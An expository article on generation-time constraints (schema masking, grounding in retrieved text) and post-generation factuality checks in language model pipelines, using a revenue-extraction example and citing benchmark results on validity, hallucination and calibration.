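# Generation-Time Constraints and Post-Generation Factuality Checks in Language Model Pipelines

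## The two kinds of safeguard and the errors they face

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. A language model pipeline is the software around it, which fetches documents, gives them to the model with an instruction, and passes the result to a person or another program. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) lists reading invoices, filling in medical records and turning documents into database entries among the most common uses of these models. The models make mistakes, and a wrong entry often looks exactly like a right one. Engineers can guard against mistakes by restricting what the model may write while it is writing and by checking the finished text against evidence.

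### How a model writes, and where a pipeline can step in

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives probability 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the program draws one word at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. If it draws "all", the model computes new probabilities for the next word, and now "the" has 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The program repeats this process until the text ends. The probability of a series of words is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In practice the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the German word "Energieinhalt"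 takes three of them.

Nothing in this loop compares the text with the facts. The model's knowledge of the world and any document in its context affect the output only by making some tokens more probable than others. The loop also runs in one direction, so each new token builds on the tokens already drawn, even if they are wrong.

A constraint is a rule that limits what the model can output during generation. A hard constraint makes violations impossible, while a soft one only makes them less likely. Most hard constraints work by masking, which sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* is a commercial example. The developer supplies a schema, which describes the fields an answer must have and the values each may take. The service then guarantees that the model will not omit a required field or invent a value that is not on a field's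 list of options. A weather schema in OpenAI's guide requires the unit to be F or C and the temperature to lie between −130 and 130.

A checker is a program or model that works on the finished text. It usually takes one claim at a time, a claim being a single statement that can be judged on its own, and tests whether the evidence entails it. Evidence entails a claim if anyone who accepts the evidence must also accept the claim. The designer can have the pipeline delete a claim that fails, send it back to the model for rewriting, or show it to a person.

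In *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints*, Ma, Lai and colleagues used language models to write technical descriptions of car software. They put structures and permitted values into a generation-time layer as far as their tools could express them. They left requirements that depend on the complete object, on relations between its parts or on the final file to a post-generation layer. They warn against treating this division as fixed, since a value that the task already states can be added to the generation-time constraint in advance.

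Generation-time constraints mostly can't prevent factual errors. A constraint can contain only what somebody knew before the model began to write, and if the pipeline already contained the answer, there would be no need to generate it.

### A record that passes its tests and is wrong

Take a company report that contains the sentence "Revenue was 4.2 million euros in 2024, up from 3.6 million in 2023." A pipeline gives the report to a model, asks for the revenue in 2023, and requires a record with three fields. The model returns this:

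```
{
  "revenue_2023_million_eur": 4.2,
  "document": "annual-report-2024",
  "quotation": "Revenue was 4.2 million euros in 2024"
}
```

The record gives revenue as 4.2, but the right answer is 3.6. The record still has all its fields, each of the right type, and 4.2 is a possible revenue. The cited document exists and contains the answer. The quotation is verbatim and includes the number 4.2.

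The format resembles ones in use. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that includes in a model's answer the cited passage, an index for the document and the passage's position in it. In an earlier copy of the guide, Anthropic promised "valid pointers to the provided documents". A pointer to the 2024 figure would meet that promise, because the promise covers whether the passage exists, not whether it supports the answer.

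This failure is called misattribution, which means attaching a real value, quotation or document to a claim that it does not support. It belongs to a wider class of wrong answers that pass every parser and validator, which *The Constraint Tax* (2026) labels "wrong-valid-schema". The paper describes parseability as "a transport property, not a task-success metric."

### Valid, supported and true

Output is valid when it satisfies its constraints, which may concern more than layout. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) separates format constraints, which impose a structure such as JSON (a common notation for records like the one above), from validity constraints, which rule out continuations of the wrong data type or length. Output that meets both kinds is valid but may still be wrong. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that returns "American country music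 artist" when the source text supports only "country music artist". The record is well formed and the type is correct, but the source doesn't support the word "American".

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) treats a claim as supported if an ordinary hearer would agree to the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source attached to the claim and s is the claim itself. This test works only on a claim that makes sense by itself. For example, "He was 25 years old" has to become "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" before anyone can check it against a source.

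The number 4.2 is also neither supported nor unsupported until it is joined to the question. It then becomes the claim "revenue in 2023 was 4.2 million euros", and nobody who has read the report would agree that the report supports it. A test that only looks for the number in the quotation misses the mistake, because it never joins the number to the question.

A claim is true when it is correct about the world, whether or not the supplied source supports it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of their test and assign the quality of the source to a separate measure. That seems right, because a claim can easily be supported by its source and still be false. Suppose the model extracts the figure correctly this time, returning 3.6 with the whole sentence as its quotation, but the report contains a misprint and the company's revenue in 2023 was 3.9 million. The record is valid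 and the report supports the claim, but the claim is false, and comparing it with the report can't reveal the error.

In a variant of the misprint case, the company later published a correction giving 3.9 million, and the model ignored it even though it was in the same document collection. The record is identical to the one in the misprint case, but a checker that searches the whole collection could now find the error, if it has a rule that later documents override earlier ones. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, call such a rule a conflict policy. They argue that any test for false output has to specify this policy, what counts as the truth, and how much of the truth the model could see.

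A supported output can also be invalid. For example, the report supports a plain reply of "3.6 million euros", but the reply is invalid in a pipeline that requires a record. A claim can also be true without support. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. They note that a researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

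Errors of this sort are usually called "hallucinations", but the example shows why that term is a poor way to classify them. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with knowledge about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the prompt or the source. Other surveys use different categories. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the overlap between the competing schemes as a sign that researchers are still settling their categories.

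### Six kinds of error

To compare safeguards, it is more useful to sort errors by what a constraint or checker would need to stop them. This gives six kinds of error.

| Kind of error | In the revenue example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong form | The quotation field is missing | Not valid |
| Value outside the permitted range | Revenue of −4.2 million, where the schema requires a positive number | Not valid |
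| Non-existent source | A document identifier that matches nothing in the collection | Not supported, and not valid either if a constraint lists the documents |
| Unsupported claim | 4.2 million given for 2023 | Can be valid, not supported |
| Claim supported by a source that is itself wrong | 3.6 million, taken from the report with the misprint | Can be valid, supported, not true |
| Omission | The question asks for both years and the record gives only 2024 | Can be valid, with every claim in it supported and true |

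Several of these errors can occur in one small object. Ma and colleagues describe a task in which a timer must trigger a certain piece of car software every 10 milliseconds. If the timer has no name, its structure is wrong. If it points to a piece of software that does not exist, its reference is empty. If its period is 0.02 seconds, its structure and references are correct, but it runs at half the required rate. This is an unsupported value if the task description is treated as the source. A repair program could remove any of these faults by deleting the timer, but the car would then lack a requested function.

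Omission therefore needs separate attention, because a checker that goes claim by claim cannot detect a missing claim. A pipeline that deletes whatever its checker flags will also create omissions. Singh and colleagues measure completeness separately from the accuracy of values, which is one way to track omissions.

The best-known examples of non-existent sources come from law, where models have cited invented court decisions with complete confidence, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Unsupported claims vary more. Some contradict the source, as 4.2 does. Others add to it. If the model had written that revenue grew because of strong exports, the report would neither confirm nor refute the statement, which might be true. An unsupported claim can also seem credible because it appears beside a correct number. Liu and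 colleagues construct a news article in which a company reports revenue of 2.1 billion dollars and misses the forecast of 2.3 billion. Their summary of the article gives the revenue correctly but falsely says that the company "exceeded analyst expectations".

Constraints can also cause errors. OpenAI warns that its models will always try to follow the schema, which can lead to hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema. If a report gave no revenue for 2023 and the schema required a number, the model would still have to write one.

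### Whether valid output still needs checking

The 4.2 record shows that output can satisfy its constraints and still be wrong, so it may need checking. Only measurement can show how common such records are once the constraints are in place, and whether a checker would find them without spoiling too much correct work. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) therefore recommends reporting validity and correctness as separate figures.

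Two rates matter most for checkers. The catch rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the fraction of unsupported claims that the checker flags. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of supported claims that it wrongly flags. For example, a pipeline might produce 100 claims, of which 80 are supported and 20 are not. If the checker flags 14 of the 20 unsupported claims and 8 of the 80 supported ones, its catch rate is 70 percent and its false-alarm rate is 10 percent. A reviewer would then read 22 flagged claims, 8 of which are supported. The other 78 claims would go through without review, and 6 of those are unsupported.

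Pipelines also use the model's own confidence, for instance to decide which claims to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list three signals of this confidence: token probabilities, statements such as "I am 80% sure", and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. These signals may disagree. Masking rescales token probabilities, so a constraint can alter the confidence score that a later stage relies on.

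Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy. In the standard formulation by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, if a model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 of them should be correct. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

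$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $N$ the number in all $M$ bins. Zero is perfect.

Suppose the model gave 50 of the 100 claims above a confidence of 0.9 and the other 50 a confidence of 0.8, and that a claim counts as correct if it is supported. (Counting only true claims as correct could give a different result, as the misprint shows.) Of the claims at 0.9, 48 are supported, so the accuracy is 0.96 and the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.06. Of those at 0.8, 32 are supported, so the accuracy is 0.64 and the gap is 0.16. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.11.

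The ECE depends on the choice of bins. With all 100 claims in one bin, the average confidence is 0.85, the accuracy is 0.80 and the ECE drops to 0.05, because underconfidence in one half partly cancels overconfidence in the other. A low ECE can also mislead because, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, constant confidence equal to overall accuracy gives an ECE of zero. If a model reported 0.80 for all 100 claims, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help find the 20 bad ones.

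## Constraints on form and permitted values

### How masking works

A simplified version of the revenue record has a single field, which must hold a number with one decimal place. Before the model writes anything, the constraint software turns this schema into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each state represents a position in the record. The first accepts only an opening brace, later ones accept the letters of the field's name, then digits, a decimal point and one more digit, and the last accepts a closing brace.

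*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested two programs that restrict a model's output to a schema. Outlines rewrites the schema as a regular expression (a pattern for text) and builds a finite-state automaton from it. XGrammar compiles the schema into a grammar and marks the allowed tokens with a string of bits.

The model writes tokens, and one token can cover several characters. The software therefore has to work out which whole tokens fit at each position. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the exact condition: a token is allowed if at least one valid way of finishing the record remains after it. At each step the program then does the following:

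1. It looks up the allowed tokens for the automaton's current state.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one.
4. It draws a token and moves the automaton to the next state.

If $p(a)$ is the model's own probability for token $a$ and $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

$$q(a) = \frac{p(a)}{Z} \text{ for } a \in A, \quad q(a) = 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a \in A} p(a)$$

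The sum $Z$ is the retained mass, the share of the model's original probability that falls on allowed tokens. Suppose the model has just written 4.2 and would close the record with probability 0.2 or add the remark "(2024)" with probability 0.8. The schema doesn't allow remarks, so the retained mass is 0.2 and the probability of the closing brace rises from 0.2 to 1. This also removes a sign of doubt that a later stage might have used.

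The time that constraints add depends on the program enforcing them. In Chavan's tests, XGrammar compiled each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and usually slowed generation by less than 4 percent. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds per schema on average, and 19.5 seconds for the slowest.

A mask is sound if every finished record it lets through satisfies the schema. It is complete if it lets through every record that satisfies the schema. An unsound mask might allow 4.2.1 as a number. An incomplete mask for a profit field might have no path for a minus sign, and then the model could never report a loss. (Nguyen and colleagues use "soundness" for something else, namely that the correct answer satisfies the constraint.)

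*Good-Enough Structured Generation*, a study of 9,558 real-world JSON schemas, found that some popular constrained decoders covered as few as 50 percent of them, where coverage concerns only the validity of the output. Part of the shortfall comes from a theoretical limit of the decoders' context-free grammars. Roughly, these grammars can describe nesting but can't compare distant parts of a record, for instance to require that all entries in a list differ. The rest comes from engineering problems, namely tokens that straddle the grammar's boundaries and automata with too many states. The study reached 95 percent coverage by letting the model write, running a validator on the result and returning any failures to the model as feedback. This typically added one to three seconds per schema.

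Even a sound mask can't guarantee a complete record, because generation can reach the token limit before the record is finished. That is probably why only 91 to 98 percent of masked outputs met the schema in one of Reddy and colleagues' mathematics tests.

### Why wrong answers gain probability too

Nguyen and colleagues add a third type to the format and validity constraints described earlier, the reasoning constraint, which restricts the reasoning a model writes before its answer. For example, the model may be required to begin with "Let's think step by step". This opening generally helped in their mathematics tests but lowered one model's accuracy by 6.6 percent on AIME 2026, a set of competition problems. They see no general way to know in advance which reasoning to enforce.

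For constraints on the answer itself they have a proof. It holds the prompt and the reasoning fixed and assumes that the correct answer, $Y^*$, satisfies the constraint. Masking divides the probability of each token in $Y^*$ by the retained mass at that step, so the probability of the whole answer becomes

$$P_{\text{mask}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z^*}, \qquad Z^* = Z_1 \times Z_2 \times \dots \times Z_T$$

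No retained mass exceeds 1, so neither does $Z^*$. If the constraint permits the correct answer, that answer's probability therefore can't fall, and it rises if the mask removes any token with positive probability at any step in generating it. If the constraint excludes the correct answer, its probability drops to zero. The formula describes random sampling, but in most of their experiments Nguyen and colleagues had the model always take the most probable token. The guarantee still holds there, because a permitted token that was already the most probable remains so when the mask removes others.

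However, the same formula applies to every valid but wrong answer, each with its own $Z$. To complete the revenue example, suppose the model has a 0.4 probability of starting with 3.6, the correct figure, and a 0.6 probability of starting with 4.2. After 3.6, it closes the record with probability 0.9 and adds a remark with probability 0.1. After 4.2, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, as before.

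| Outcome | No mask | Mask | Discard invalid records and draw again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6, valid and right | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 4.2, valid and wrong | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Not valid | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |

The mask makes the right answer slightly more likely, as the proof requires, but it makes the wrong answer much more likely because it removes most of what the model would have written after the wrong answer. Without the mask, a parser would have rejected 52 percent of the records, and someone would have noticed the problem. With the mask, 48 of those 52 percentage points become well-formed wrong answers.

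Drawing again keeps the original three-to-one ratio of the right answer to the other valid answer. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes grammar-aligned decoding, a family of methods meant to approximate this third column. Sampling exactly from the column's distribution is intractable in general.

These numbers are made up, but the same effect appears in Nguyen and colleagues' data. When asked to join the last letters of eight names, Llama3-8B never produced the required JSON without a mask. With a format mask, all of its output parsed but only 1.8 percent was correct, so about 98 in every 100 visible failures became valid wrong answers. On grade-school word problems, by contrast, a mask that also required a non-negative whole number took Gemma2-9B from 0.2 percent parseable to fully parseable, and from no correct answers to 86.7 percent. Many of the outputs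 that failed to parse in these experiments had the JSON inside a code block or after free text, and the strict scoring counted them all as wrong. A mask helps a lot when the model can do the task but gets the format wrong, but it hides the failure when the model can't do the task.

A validity constraint can also correct a slip in the answer. In an easier version of the task, with four names, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but answered "oya". With a constraint requiring exactly four letters, it answered "oyaa". Adding such constraints to a format mask raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points. They worked because the task fixed the length of the answer.

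The permitted values also need to match the prompt. When Nguyen and colleagues told models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but allowed only alternatives such as "Good" or "Bad", Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.6 to 83.4 percent, even though each allowed word was clearly positive or negative.

### Small models under a mask

Chavan measured validity and content accuracy separately in five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each model did 14 tasks once with no mask, once with Outlines and once with XGrammar, for a total of 210 runs. The tasks included writing JSON objects, extracting data from a receipt and calling functions, which means writing a structured request for another program to carry out. Content accuracy ranges from 0 to 1. For extraction, it is the share of fields with the expected value. For function calls, choosing the right functions counts for half the score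 and including the required parameters counts for the other half.

| Model | Valid, no mask | Valid, either mask | Content, no mask | Content, Outlines | Content, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
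| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The masks eliminated type errors. On the receipt, two models had written prices as text, either in quotation marks ("4.98") or with a dollar sign, and scored zero. When the masks forced them to write numbers, both gave the correct prices.

Another task needed two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search, with or without a mask, and the record was still valid because the schema required only one call. Llama-3.2-1B under XGrammar wrote both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because the score depends only on whether a parameter is present, not on what it contains. The content scores in the table are therefore somewhat too high.

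Chavan designed the 14 tasks by hand, and with so few tasks, a single failure moves validity by 7 points. The best model had almost no room to improve. The results are good evidence that masks fix type errors and missing fields in small models, but they can't show how often valid records are wrong in production or with larger models.

### Required fields with nothing to put in them

A required field can force a model to invent a value, as with the missing revenue figure earlier. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how often this happens with unanswerable questions. One question asks how people reacted to a social-media post, but the input gives only the counts of 12,400 likes and 870 replies, without the text of any reply. Thirteen models answered in prose, in a schema that permitted "insufficient_evidence" or an empty value in every field, and in a schema that required concrete values.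 GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2 percent of its prose answers, in none of its answers under the first schema, and in all 40 under the second.

The effect is striking, but it appears mostly in GPT-5.5. Eight of the nine open-weight models (models anyone can download) invented reactions in at least 82 percent of their prose answers, so the required fields could not raise the rate much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 98 percent of prose answers and 90 percent of answers in either schema. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented nothing under the required schema, but only because it refused to fill in the form all 40 times. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 39 of 53 times.

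A mask would prevent such refusals in prose, but Usman gave the closed models the schema only as an instruction, so how they would behave under a mask is unknown. Usman did apply a mask to five open-weight models. They invented reactions in 98 to 100 percent of trials when the mask did not allow the value "insufficient_evidence", and in 100 percent when it did. They never chose that value for the overall sentiment, though two of them sometimes chose it for how controversial the post was.

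The type of field also affected whether the model invented information. Given a support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment in all 20 trials, choosing from a fixed list. In the free-text field for a quotation, it wrote that no quote was available. The list of permitted values therefore caused invention where free text allowed an honest answer, even though the list looks like the safer design. When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

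In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight open-weight models to list items from real documents, such as the requests in an email. They set a minimum of three or five items where the document contained fewer.

| Condition | Lists with more entries than the document has items |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% |
| Minimum stated in the prompt | 55.4% |
| Minimum enforced by a mask | 90.1% |
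| Minimum enforced, "N/A" permitted | 51.0% |

When asked for at least three requests from an email that contained only one, Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, another sentence from the email and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". Most padding was copied from the source in this way. About half of the extra entries under a stated minimum would pass a check that each entry appears in the source. However, enforcing the minimum led to the fewest real items being missed.

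Only 0.3 percent of 9,542 public schemas require at least two entries in a list. A minimum of one is more common, at 7.7 percent for the kinds of list that Barali and Paudel counted, and it can still cause errors. On documents with nothing to extract, using a mask to require one entry raised the share of outputs with at least one entry from 34.9 percent to 82.4 percent. Permitting "N/A" lowered that share to 30.0 percent.

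Whether a permitted "not stated" value helps depends on the model. It removed the problem for GPT-5.5, helped a good deal on average in Barali and Paudel's tests, and did not help Usman's masked models. Model size probably explains part of the difference, because the two smallest models in Barali and Paudel's study also hardly used the option. Their prompt also told the models to write "N/A" when information was missing. The option takes little effort to add and makes the remaining errors easier to count. *ExtractBench* (2026), an extraction benchmark, counts a value as a hallucination when the reference answer is explicitly empty, and a missing field as an omission when the reference has a value. A schema that never permits an empty value forces a hallucination whenever the reference is empty.

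A retry that repeats the validator's demand can produce the same valid but wrong answers as a mask. Barali and Paudel took lists that were shorter than the stated minimum, many of them truthful, and sent them back once with the validator's error message. The share of these lists with too many entries rose from 10.0 to 69.0 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14.0 to 78.3 percent for Kimi K3. The 95 percent coverage figure for JSON schemas doesn't show which valid records are wrong.

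### What providers promise

The providers guarantee the form of the output. Anthropic's developer guide lists guarantees of valid JSON, field types and required fields, and says developers don't need to retry requests because of schema violations.

Even with these constraints, an output may not follow the required form. OpenAI's models can refuse a request on safety grounds, and the service marks the refusal so that software can detect it. Anthropic advises developers to retry with a higher token limit when an output is incomplete. Anthropic's grammar constrains only the final response, not the reasoning before it.

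Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) also states that the feature does not affect model performance. Researchers disagree about whether masking in general does.

### Whether masking lowers accuracy

The dispute goes back to experiments by Tam and colleagues in 2024. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) summarises them as showing that instructions to answer in JSON, XML or YAML made models reason worse, and that stricter formats did more damage. But a pipeline that adopts structured output usually adds both a description of the format to the prompt and a mask that enforces it.

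Reddy and colleagues mostly blame the mask. They measure how far it shifts the model's probabilities at each step by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how two distributions differ. For a mask that retains probability mass $Z$, this equals $\log(1/Z)$, so a retained mass of 0.9 gives about 0.1 and one of 0.2 gives 1.6. The total for a whole output is the expected sum over its steps. They prove that the expected score, counting invalid outputs as zero, can't change by more than the square root of half this total. The limit is weak because it allows any change once the total reaches 2, and two forced tokens with a retained mass of 0.3 each would exceed that. But the mechanism is plausible. A model about to begin with "The answer is" has to begin with a brace instead, and everything after that builds on text it would rarely have written. In their example, the correct solution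 to 3(2x − 1) = 81 is x = 14, but the masked model gives x = 27, which is only the result of the first step of the calculation.

In draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the model first writes a free draft, then writes the record under a mask with the draft in its context. The draft makes the required tokens more probable, so the mask retains more of the probability mass. On grade-school word problems, this method raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 15.2 to 39.0 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 86.4 to 95.2 percent for one with 14 billion.

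The draft clearly helps, but the evidence that the mask lowered accuracy is weaker. On MATH500, a harder problem set, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 76.0 percent with a plain prompt, 70.8 percent when the prompt described the format and 47.6 percent when a mask enforced it. The first two figures count right answers in any format. In the paper's main comparison, which counts malformed output as wrong, format instructions alone scored 47.0 percent, about the same as the mask. So the mask seems to lower accuracy a lot if the pipeline could have read the loosely formatted answers, but not if it would have discarded them.

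Nguyen and colleagues keep the prompt and expected format the same, count unparseable answers as wrong, and find that masked decoding matches or beats unmasked decoding. Much of the gain comes from answers that would otherwise have failed to parse. A model that follows the format without a mask gives a cleaner test of whether masking affects the answers themselves. Qwen3-8B's JSON parsed every time on the eight-name task, and its accuracy was 34.4 percent with and without a format mask. This also fits Reddy and colleagues' theory, since a mask that removes almost nothing should have little effect.

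Lee and colleagues come closest to settling the matter because they too accept right answers in the wrong format, and they find a much smaller effect. Across six open-weight models, average accuracy was 61.5 percent in free form, 57.3 percent when the prompt requested a format and 55.7 percent with a mask as well, so most of the loss came from the prompt. The mask raised format compliance from 55.7 to 92.2 percent. Some losses were larger than the average. On mathematics in JSON, Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points from the format request and 12.7 with the mask, and SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 and 22.8. Masking seems to harm reasoning somewhat in some models, though less than Reddy and colleagues' comparison suggests.

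Recent closed models mostly avoid losing accuracy when their output format is constrained. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or no accuracy with JSON, but larger losses occurred with other formats. Under an XML mask, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points, and some of its answer fields held placeholders like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

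Fan reports an apparently contradictory result on hard mathematics, where Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7 to 52.5 percent when the prompt asked for JSON. But Fan's schema was long, with fields for known values, the approach and verified steps, and much of the loss came from output that hit the token limit. Lee and colleagues' schema had only reasoning and an answer. Claude Opus 4.7 also fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent in Fan's test on competition mathematics, a difference of seven answers out of 133. Both results concern a requested format, so they provide little evidence about masks. The largest drop in the paper was for GPT-4o-mini, from 60 to 10 percent, when the interface forced it to answer with a function call and it wrote no reasoning first.

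The researchers agree more on the solution, which is to let the model reason before the constraint takes effect, than on the cause of the problem. Writing a free answer and reformatting it in a second pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of Lee and colleagues' 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, but used roughly twice as many tokens. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version that uses fewer tokens, in which the model reasons freely and the mask applies only to the final answer.

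The second pass mostly copies the draft's answer into the required format. When Reddy and colleagues tested four models on mathematics, 73 to 84 percent of correct drafts led to a correct record, so formatting still spoiled a fair number. Only 0.2 to 3.3 percent of wrong drafts led to a correct record. Nearly all the other wrong drafts led to a wrong answer, usually in valid JSON.

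## Grounding generation in retrieved text and stored facts

A schema contains no facts, so a mask built from one can't correct a factual error. To affect the content, a pipeline has to supply information during generation. The loosest method is to put documents in the prompt and ask the model to rely on them. Stricter methods score each possible next token by how well it fits the evidence, and the strictest methods mask every token that would not continue a fact from a database.

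### Documents in the prompt

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program looks for passages that match the question and copies them into the prompt, often with an instruction such as "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." The added text is a soft constraint because the model can still generate any token. In the revenue example, the annual report contains both 3.6 and 4.2, so adding it to the prompt makes both more likely than other numbers, but the model still has to pick the right one.

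The search may miss the right document or return an outdated one. The model may also misread the passage, add something to it, or answer instead from what it learned in training, as in the Sherlock Holmes example.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a Grounding test that measures how well models keep to a supplied document, with no search step. Human writers paired each request with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as finance, medicine and law, and an instruction to use only that document. The requests call for long answers, such as summaries, and do not require mathematics or expert knowledge.

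Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge every answer, and the score is the average of their pass rates. An answer fails if even one claim that needs support lacks it, or if the answer is too vague to be useful. For example, when asked why a company's revenue fell, a model could write "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports that sentence, but the sentence gives none of the reasons.

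| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

These scores date from December 2025, and the models now have successors. Even among the models tested, newer ones did not reliably score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5.

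About a quarter of answers can fail even when very few claims lack support. If an answer contains 20 claims and each has an independent 98.5 percent chance of being supported, about 26 percent of such answers will fail because they contain at least one unsupported claim.

The judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers. Their figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 49 percent of the unsupported answers and GPT-5 caught 68 percent, with false-alarm rates of 17 and 27 percent. At those rates, a model whose answers were all supported and useful would score only about 78 percent, so the best model may be much closer to perfect than its score suggests. This correction is rough, because a model with no supported answers would still score about 42 percent, yet o3 scored 36. Either the judges' error rates differ between models or o3 lost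 points for vague answers. Both judges were also among the models tested, coming second and third, and models tend to favour their own output.

Deployed tools must find the right documents as well as use them. Blake (2026), in *Rupp Pfalzgraf Cuts Motion Prep by 75% Using Lexis+ AI*, cites a 2025 study by Stanford's RegLab that tested legal research tools on verifiable questions. The hallucination rate was 17 percent for Lexis+ AI, 33 percent for Westlaw and 43 percent for GPT-4. Access to a legal database seems to help, but the products may also use different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of retrieval alone. GPT-4 dates from 2023, which suggests the figures describe an earlier generation of tools.

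Fabricated legal material still reaches the courts. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions involving such material, most in cases where people represented themselves. We can't calculate an error rate from this count because nobody knows how many filings used AI without such mistakes. The count also doesn't show how many of the faulty filings were written using a tool with retrieval.

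### Scoring tokens against a source

A pipeline can give the source more influence by adding a classifier, a second model that estimates whether the text so far agrees with it. Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *KCTS*, look for the text that maximises the product

$$P(y \mid x)\, f(y, k)$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the language model's probability for the text $y$ given the prompt $x$, and $f(y, k)$ is the classifier's estimated probability that the source $k$ supports $y$.

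The simplest way to use this product is to compute it for each candidate token. Suppose the model has written "Revenue in 2023 was" and gives 4.2 a probability of 0.6 and 3.6 a probability of 0.4. If the classifier scores them at 0.2 and 0.9, the products are 0.12 and 0.36, so the program writes 3.6. But if the classifier only checked whether each number appeared in the report, it would give both the same score, and the program would write 4.2.

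Unfinished text is hard to judge, because whether the source supports a sentence often depends on how it ends. KCTS therefore explores possible continuations before it commits to a token. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program builds a tree of possible next moves and spends most of its effort on the promising ones:

1. Starting from the text so far, the program moves down the tree. At each branch it picks the token $i$ with the highest value of

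$$\bar{V}_i + c\,P_i\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_i}$$

Here $\bar{V}_i$ is the average classifier score of the continuations tried through that token, $P_i$ is the model's probability for it, $n_i$ is how many times the program has tried it, and $N$ is the number of visits to the branching point. The first term favours tokens that have scored well. The second favours tokens to which the model gives high probability but which the program has rarely tried. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two.
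2. When the program reaches the end of a branch, it adds the model's most likely next tokens to the tree.
3. The classifier scores the partial text at that point.
4. The program uses this score to update the averages along the path back to the start.

After a fixed number of rounds, the program writes the token it has visited most often and begins again for the next one.

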